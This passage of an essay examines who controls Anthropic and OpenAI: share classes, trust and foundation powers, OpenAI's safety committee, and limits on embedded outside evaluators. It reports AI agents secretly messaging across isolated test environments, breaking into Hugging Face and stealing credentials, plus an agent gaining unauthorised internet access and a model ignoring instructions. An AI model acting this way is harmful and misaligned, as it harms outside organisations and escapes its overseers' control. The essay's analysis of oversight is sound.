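| Passing a stockholder proposal | Four founders | Four founders |
| Selling the company | The board, with stockholders' approval | Four directors or four founders |
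| Giving up public benefit status | The board, with stockholders' approval | Four directors or four founders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Four directors | Four directors |
| Stopping a model release | Four directors | Four directors |

Public stockholders do not appear in the right-hand column. The founders' veto in the first four rows is open, since Anthropic discloses it to prospective buyers of the stock. In the last two rows, the outcome depends on who the fourth director is.

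### The seventh director

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the usual account that the trust's single Class T share elects four of seven directors. An Associated Press account of the filing adds that the seventh director needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

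These accounts are compatible if the trust votes on four seats but can fill only three of them on its own. This is the most likely reading, and it makes Anthropic's board very similar to Larch AI's. Larch AI is the imaginary developer whose board has three directors for the founders, three for the trust and a seventh whom both sides must accept.

Suppose the trustees believe the chief executive is releasing models recklessly. They cannot dismiss him, so they ask their directors to do it. If the three directors they chose freely refuse, the trustees can replace them. That gives the trustees three reliable votes out of seven, but Founder LLC can make sure the other side also has three. The seventh director then decides whether the chief executive keeps his job.

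As at Larch, the trust has little reason to propose anyone who seems eager to confront the founders, though the seventh director might be entirely independent once elected. Anthropic plans to introduce three-year terms only after the founders' era, so until then the seventh director may need the committee's consent again every year.

The trust can remove Class T directors as well as elect them. If this power covers the seventh seat, the trustees could dismiss a director who always sided with the founders, but they would need the committee's consent to replace her. While the seat was empty, a three-to-three split would leave the chief executive in office, as at Larch, so the trustees would often do better to keep a director they disliked.

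Control of the nominating committee therefore matters a lot. Daniela Amodei sits on it, which Anthropic's exemption as a controlled company permits, but she does not necessarily control it. Boards normally choose their own committees, so four directors could probably replace its members unless the charter or bylaws prevent this. Those four would have to include the seventh director, so the first person to hold that seat could affect who is allowed to hold it next.

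If four directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not vote to reinstate him, because that decision belongs to the board. They could still keep him on the board in one of the seats that Class F controls. He might lose his vote in Founder LLC, because Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the people who may vote there as "continuing" founders, and a dismissed founder may not count as one.

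Whether the committee's consent is a hidden veto depends on which of Anthropic's descriptions a person has read. Someone who knows only that the trust can appoint a majority of the board would expect the trust's chosen directors to be able to replace the chief executive, and would be surprised that the committee must consent. An investor who read the prospectus carefully would already know about this requirement.

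### Can stockholders overrule the trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, because the stakes would be higher and Anthropic would have learned more by then.

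This is a reasonable precaution, because someone would need to be able to stop the trustees, who answer to no voters, if they began to damage the company for no good reason. In a paper that Fortune describes, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard defend investors' power to remove such guardians.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the AI safety researcher Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out that the failsafe might leave the trust without real power. Anthropic had published neither the thresholds nor the trust's detailed terms, so outsiders could not tell how many stockholders, or which ones, it would take to overrule the trustees. If a few large investors were enough, the trustees could elect directors only as long as those investors tolerated the results. He objected that Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety before profit without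 showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, though he did not claim to know that it was powerless.

Stein-Perlman then ordered the charter from the State of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that the voting thresholds were the only new information that was even moderately important. He thought his concerns still stood in some form, but saw the absence of anything alarming as slightly good news.

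There were two ways to change the trust before November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). One required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities of both the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock. The second is more worrying for anyone who hoped the trust could resist an alliance of founders and investors, because a simple majority of each is a much lower threshold than 75% of the voting power.

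The reported threshold is now 85% of the voting power. What this means depends on whether Class F counts towards it.

If it does, the founders can block any change on their own, because everyone else has 49.9% of the vote. To pass a change, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, which is about 70% of the remaining votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9). The founders also own Class A shares. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion for the seven of them, including some options. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies about 13 billion shares outstanding. The founders therefore own about 13% of the company, and perhaps 16% of the shares that can vote, if all of Google's and Amazon's stock is Class N. With these shares included, they would need about 65% of everyone else's votes to pass a change.

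If Class F does not count, the founders have only those Class A votes. They need just over 15% to block a change, so they would still be very close to a veto. If the rule counts all outstanding shares, holders who don't vote would also help them block it. Passing a change would be much harder, because the founders would need more than 80% of the other votes.

The founders cannot end the trust alone, whether or not Class F counts. If it counts, they can almost certainly stop investors from ending the trust, and if it doesn't, they still have a good chance of stopping them. This answers a large part of Stein-Perlman's original worry, which was mainly about investors. The trust's survival now depends much more on whether the founders want to keep it.

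It is unclear from accounts of the prospectus whether Class F votes count toward changing the trust. Class F reportedly has 50.1% of the vote on "general" stockholder matters, which may not include changing the trust. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That is hard to explain if the only way to do this is with 85% of the Class A and Class F votes, since employees would have to hold about two-thirds of the stock that the founders do not. It makes more sense if Class E votes count heavily here, or if founders and employees have a separate way to overrule the trust, as founders and investors had under the old charter.

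Thezvi's reading of the filing supports the idea that the founders need allies to end the trust, but those allies may be Anthropic's staff rather than outside investors. Anyone with the current charter can check this by seeing which classes vote on an amendment to the Class T provisions, and whether they vote together or separately.

An alliance of founders and employees is less reassuring than a broad 85% of stockholders. Employees work for the founders, and most presumably admire them or they would work elsewhere. Suppose the trust's directors and the seventh director dismissed Dario Amodei, and the staff objected as strongly as OpenAI's did in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, but Anthropic's might be able to join the founders in voting to take away the trust's power to choose directors. But employees who thought the founders had become reckless could protect the trust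 by refusing to vote with them. Class E votes also depend mostly on pledges to charity, so they favour employees who have given up some of their financial interest.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. If the stock passed to someone not bound by the mission, a clause would still require the directors to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). But those provisions leave directors a great deal of discretion, and the clause does not keep in place the people most likely to take the duty seriously.

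### What the trust has done with its power

The clearest evidence of the trust's influence is the people it has put on the board. Shah, the trust's chair, said it chose Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society. Daniela Amodei praised Narasimhan for overseeing the approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding whether a product is safe enough to release. However, regulators check drugs before anyone can sell them, and an AI developer's board may have no equivalent check to rely on.

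Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell as of the October filing. Both have run or advised large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would need technical help to question what management told them. Some of that help might come from METR, the outside evaluator whose staff now work inside Anthropic.

CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. This advice could matter more than votes, because the trustees elect most of the directors and managers therefore have a reason to listen. It could also have no effect. Anthropic does not publish the advice or say when it has followed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trust has ever changed a decision about a model.

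When his term as a trustee ended, Robinson said in a statement published by Anthropic that he had been impressed by how well the leadership's commitment to safety and public benefit had endured as the company grew. He knew much more than any outside critic and had no financial stake. But departing trustees rarely criticise a company in its own announcement. His remarks were also about the goodwill of Anthropic's leaders, and a check is most useful when goodwill fails.

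No dispute between the trust and the founders has become public. As with Pell Labs, this proves little. The trustees may be powerless, the two sides may agree on most things, or managers may drop plans they expect the trustees to dislike. The trustees' private correspondence might show which is true, but no outsider has seen it. Stein-Perlman asked for a demonstration that the trust could do something stockholders disliked. The trust's powers have become clearer, but so far nobody has publicly tested them.

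### Suppliers without votes

Google and Amazon cannot vote their Class N stock, but they sell Anthropic much of the computing power it needs. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. It also has a $31 billion agreement with Microsoft.

These contracts limit a cautious board in a way that no share class does, because Anthropic must keep paying even if the directors hold back a profitable model. In its November filing, Anthropic reported total commitments of about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It could afford a short delay, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover almost two years of payments at that rate without any revenue. A delay of several years would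 be harder to afford, at least if rivals kept releasing better models.

Anthropic is less exposed to any single supplier than OpenAI was in 2023. Google would hesitate to cut off Anthropic, which owes it $111 billion and in which it owns more than $100 billion of stock. Amazon is in nearly the same position. Neither could easily do alone what Microsoft did to OpenAI, but both might want Anthropic to keep growing fast enough to pay them.

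## How far does the OpenAI Foundation control OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI, appoints every director of the company beneath it, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. These formal powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, which votes on four of seven board seats and may be able to fill only three of them freely. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board, so overruling the company would need votes from people who help govern it.

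### What the attorneys general obtained

Until 2025 the nonprofit's board governed OpenAI's business directly, so four directors were able to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement by having a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and it did. On 28 October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

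According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company restructured to help it raise money and keep talented staff, while the Foundation would keep it to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for some twenty commitments. The California Department of Justice (2025) put them in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists mostly the same ones. The Foundation's control depends on special stock called Class N, and not on its 26% stake. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but that is its non-voting stock.) As long as the Foundation holds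 Class N, it alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- merge or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other stock that can vote on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

### Who else can remove a director

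The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but omits "sole" for the power to remove them, because the company's charter lets stockholders remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers and advocates who had campaigned against the original plan, stockholders need two-thirds of their votes to remove a director and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

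If the stakes at closing still applied and every share had one vote, a removal the Foundation opposed would need 66.7 of the other 74 percentage points, or 90% of everyone else's votes. Its opponents would need Microsoft's support, because employees and other investors had only 47%. The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that it could have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, in which case 86% of the other votes would be enough.

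Stockholders rarely agree to that extent, but Microsoft and almost all the staff were on the same side in November 2023. With that much agreement, stockholders could remove three directors in a year from a board of nine. They could use this power to punish directors for putting the mission ahead of profit, but they couldn't install directors who would put profit first, because the Foundation would choose the replacements.

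The Foundation keeps its own rights until it gives up its Class N stock, which only its board can decide to do. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N stock. None of these requires the attorney general's approval, and an attorney general who wanted to stop one would probably have to go to court within the 21 days. The notice requirement does not expressly cover surrendering the stock without amending the charter, although that would presumably count as a change of control.

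### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft's old approval right over "Major Decisions" let it veto the restructuring. It cannot appoint a director of the new company, because the Foundation appoints all of them. The memorandum mentions no veto for Microsoft, but a memorandum between a nonprofit and a state would not necessarily list one.

Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights used to exclude AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern, but Not For Private Gain reports that they no longer do. Under the old terms, the nonprofit could have decided that humanity would be better off if nobody sold AGI.

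The Foundation can still halt a release by OpenAI. But the public documents give its safety committee authority over OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is neither. If Microsoft already held a model under its licence, the committee might be unable to stop Microsoft from releasing it. Whether this gap exists depends on the terms of the licence. If it does, it could be important, because the public would reasonably assume that a halted model stays unreleased.

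### A duty to consider only the mission

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter allows directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This rule is also the best defence of the overlapping boards. Someone who sits on both has the same duty on each when dealing with these issues, so in theory they have no conflict of loyalties.

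Much then depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", except to include whatever safety committee members do in that role. Suppose a new training technique would make a model cheaper and more capable but its reasoning harder to monitor. If the directors treat using it as a safety decision, they must ignore the savings, and the committee has a right of approval. If they treat it as a product decision, they can weigh the savings against the risk, and the committee may never see it. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that OpenAI used such a technique in Astra, its flagship model. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and regrets that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying.

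The mission does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, told Fortune (2026) that this will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release would benefit humanity most, and so make the profitable choice without considering profit. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe.

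The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. The Charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Because the promise is not in the certificate, Not For Private Gain considers it not legally binding.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to want growth. It holds a warrant that will give it significant additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias decisions about releases. The incentive is weaker than a personal one because the money would go to charity and not to the directors. Still, directors who expect to cure diseases with the proceeds might be more willing to approve a model.

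### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures for a model, "up to and including halting the release", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to have a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Investors had similar consent rights at Goosehead and Moelis & Company, but the purpose of this one is to protect the public.

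OpenAI had to send this contract to California's attorney general but has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" but does not explain what that practice was.

If the company released a model against the committee's wishes, the Foundation could sue it or replace its directors. Normally the Foundation's board would have to authorise either step, which takes six of eleven votes. At least four of those votes would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board, so enforcing the committee's veto depends on their support.

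The same directors could probably change the committee too. The memorandum requires only the chair to stay off the company's board, so people who sit on both boards can make up a majority of the committee. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum has no such rule for replacing the committee's members. The board could therefore replace a chair who resisted it with a more compliant one, without changing the committee's authority. There is no sign that OpenAI's board has considered this, and the attorneys general could go to court if it did replace the chair this way. The memorandum can end only with the written consent of both sides.

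### Nine directors on both boards

OpenAI says that shared directors help its mission and commercial success advance together and avoid "fragmented governance". Shared directors also probably know more about the company than a Foundation board of outsiders would.

Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors can keep their two roles apart. If they are loyal mainly to the company, it argues, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors becomes "effectively meaningless" as a way to protect the mission. The power would then mostly protect sitting directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

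The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the directors' duties to each board, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A second remedy gave OpenAI a year to add another director who sits only on the Foundation's board, as the SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's original trustees. He also joined the SSC, and he attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

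The memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. Both phrases could mean that someone would leave the company's board. Instead, OpenAI added a new director to the Foundation's board alone, which satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement and arguably California's. It had also added two people to both boards in July. The share of Foundation directors who sit on both boards has therefore fallen only from seven of eight (88%) to nine of eleven (82%).

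Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government, so he can tell whether the test results that managers present measure the right thing. His role is also unlikely to be merely symbolic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

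### A board that judges its own independence

Most of the company's directors must be independent. The memorandum rules out employees, managers and anyone who, "in the determination of the PBC Board", has a relationship that could compromise their judgement, so the board decides whether its own members qualify.

Altman is the only employee among the nine. If nothing else counted, eight of the nine would be independent. But Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of them, including Altman:

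- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined in July, run banks that buy from OpenAI.

If every tie of this kind disqualified a director, only three of the nine would be independent. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, adds that Altman and D'Angelo personally own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum.

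Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A large bank can buy its AI from someone else, and its chief executive gains little if OpenAI releases a model a month early. The OpenAI Foundation chose Vélez and Vince for their experience of leading global institutions, which is a normal reason to appoint a director. Owning shares in a supplier is more serious, because their value may depend on how fast OpenAI grows. But D'Angelo was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so a business tie does not determine how a director will vote. Outsiders could judge these ties better if OpenAI published the standard its board applies.

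### Part-time members and the company's information

As the SSC's chair, Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about safety. This gives him the same access as the company's directors, but it doesn't help if managers tell neither board about a problem.

The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a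 question about staff for safety research and may have fairly described who does that work, but it was an odd description of a body that is supposed to check that work.

The company may not be to blame for the lack of staff. It has to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation could probably demand a team of engineers for the committee now. Engineers on loan would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee might do better to hire some of its own. The committee might also learn from the four outside groups that, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began assessing the company's models and safeguards from the inside in November 2026.

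### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony, the transcript of which Not For Private Gain quotes. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

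Kolter testified under oath, and his account fits the exception to rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a board withholds approval until it has seen evidence. The committee has delayed several models, so it is evidently not a pure formality.

His testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and how much the delays hurt OpenAI, so we can't tell how strong the committee is. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept its authority even when a delay hurts the company, or because it only asked for short delays when nobody was in a hurry. A long delay to a flagship model while a competitor was gaining customers would be much better evidence of the committee's strength.

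### The Hugging Face incident

On 12 May, OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages they were not supposed to be able to send. Two months later, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence of events from published investigations and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in supposedly separate test environments start using an improvised message board |
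| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to an evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Over a weekend, about 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. It had monitors that read the models' reasoning, but it had not been running those monitors on these evaluations.

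The committee's best-known power covers releases, so it did not apply while OpenAI was testing the models. Its wider authority did apply, since it oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". The decisions to let the evaluation continue in June and to resume in July were both about safety on any sensible reading.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this before the attack. If it hadn't, it lacked the information to do its job, and the obvious remedy is a rule about which incidents managers must report. If it had heard and allowed the tests to continue, it made a bad decision, perhaps based on a reassuring summary. Neither case involves a hidden veto, because nobody stopped the committee from acting. But the public could reasonably have expected a safety committee to catch a problem that lasted two months.

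OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August it paused much of its work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. In late September it again suspended the development of some models after an agent gained unauthorised access to the internet, and it scrapped a new version of Astra that often ignored instructions. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI* attributes the September decisions to the company and does not mention the committee. These costly decisions would be good evidence of a working check if the committee had required them. If managers made them alone, they are evidence of welcome caution by the managers rather than of a check.

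Astra also exposed a problem with the rules the committee works from. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, lists no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. The company was supposed to add them before any model reached that level. Instead, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks and then worked out the safeguards. The committee could have insisted on seeing the safeguards in writing before it approved Astra, and it may have done so.

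California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. A year earlier, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said his agreement ensured "safety will be prioritized".

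The suit relies on state laws on public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which also apply to companies without a nonprofit parent. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such attacks. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised the same office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations", though it might have legal reasons for caution in an investigation. The lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to produce the committee's minutes.

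### Is the control illusory?

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, considers the Foundation's control illusory and called the restructuring "impermissible" on the day OpenAI completed it. *OpenAI Report Card* similarly argues that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident.

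Not For Private Gain's assessment is more mixed. In 2025 it called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. In a September 2026 review, it rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, including the committee's approval right, although OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that the contract is still in place. It called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three: the duty to consider only the mission, the resources for the Foundation, and the independent majority. The other four were unclear, only partly met or not yet due.

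OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". This is defensible on formal powers alone, because Anthropic's trust cannot halt a release, does not appoint every director, and has no rule requiring directors to ignore profit when they decide about safety.

Calling the Foundation's control "illusory" seems too strong, given the delays that Kolter described. The public documents also show no outsider who can overrule the Foundation on safety, apart from the possible gap in Microsoft's licence. The more likely danger is that the Foundation keeps all its rights while nine people who see the company's problems mainly from the company's side decide not to use them. Two determined directors and a few allies could prevent that, but the public cannot know whether those allies exist.

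### The missing report and the planned listing

The company promised public reports on its progress toward the mission "at least annually". Not For Private Gain expected the first around the end of October 2026 and asked OpenAI to explain in it what the committee had known about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December. The memorandum sets no exact date, so the company may argue that it is not late.

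A stock market listing could reveal more. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It now plans to list in 2027 (Mint, *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*). The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants Bonta to revisit the agreement before the listing, according to the Economic Security Project.

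Because the Foundation appoints all the directors, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, as Anthropic does. It would then not have to follow the exchange's rules on independent directors, but it would still have to follow the similar ones in the memorandum. Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 15%, the other stockholders would need 78% of their votes to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, down from 90% at the start.

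If OpenAI listed its shares, it would have to file its material contracts. These would probably include the one that gives the SSC its approval right, because investors would want to know who can stop the company from selling its main product. Investors may therefore learn what "safety and security" covers before the public, whom the committee is meant to protect.

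## How can outside evaluators and regulators be left with checks in name only?

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of them came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

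An investigation this short can miss a great deal even if the company doesn't object to any of the findings. Directors can demand documents from managers, but an external overseer such as METR usually sees only what the developer agrees to show it. To constrain a developer, an overseer needs access to the evidence, a scope that covers the important questions, enough skilled staff, freedom to publish, secure funding, and some consequence when it objects. If the developer controls even one of these, the others may not help much.

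### Two versions of "employee-like access"

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors the models it uses internally, and testing a finished model reveals little about that.

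An embedded evaluator works inside the company and uses some of its internal systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. So it shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

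OpenAI signed separate agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under OpenAI's published protocols, each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Transluce's and Apollo's at OpenAI. Its sources are CNA, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for Apollo's terms, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

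| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything too sensitive or technically infeasible to share | Any extra access that Transluce requests |
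| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact; nothing on internal-only models |
| Can it publicly say that restrictions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

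Anthropic's terms are clearly more generous. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic's exclusions are not trivial. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that details of model architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally share these details, after an internal review, when the assessment really requires them, so it decides when that condition is met.

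### A narrow question

METR will begin its work at OpenAI by examining misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broader survey, and thezvi adds that METR asked to analyse internal incidents. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

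An agreed scope can work like a veto even if no one later refuses a request. METR could do excellent work on one training run, publish all of it, and still miss a dangerous decision made elsewhere in the company. A narrow scope also has advantages, because six people with four months and no particular question might accomplish very little. Letting the evaluator choose the question would remove most of the concern.

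Goodfire's assignment is less like oversight. Its researchers will study how models work internally, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Thezvi compares this to contract work. The work may make the models safer, but a company that helps OpenAI debug its training is poorly placed to tell the public that the training was reckless.

### Talking to the staff

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI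 replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo might need OpenAI's logs to prove this, and OpenAI could withhold them on security grounds. If OpenAI also declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn that the system had been off. The rule does protect OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, which are common in casual conversation.

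OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. The ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may give the remaining staff another reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

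### Who does the work

METR had much more time for a recent study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That adds up to roughly 140 working days, whereas the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 on site between them.

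A developer can also influence who the evaluators are. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but OpenAI could also use confidentiality as a pretext for rejecting a researcher who often criticises the company in public.

Developers have discussed stricter conditions. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carrying a Reuters report, describes proposals to have their own employees watch evaluators at work and to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would reduce leaks, but it would also make it harder for anyone to compare developers, and few people can do this work.

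### Who decides what the public reads

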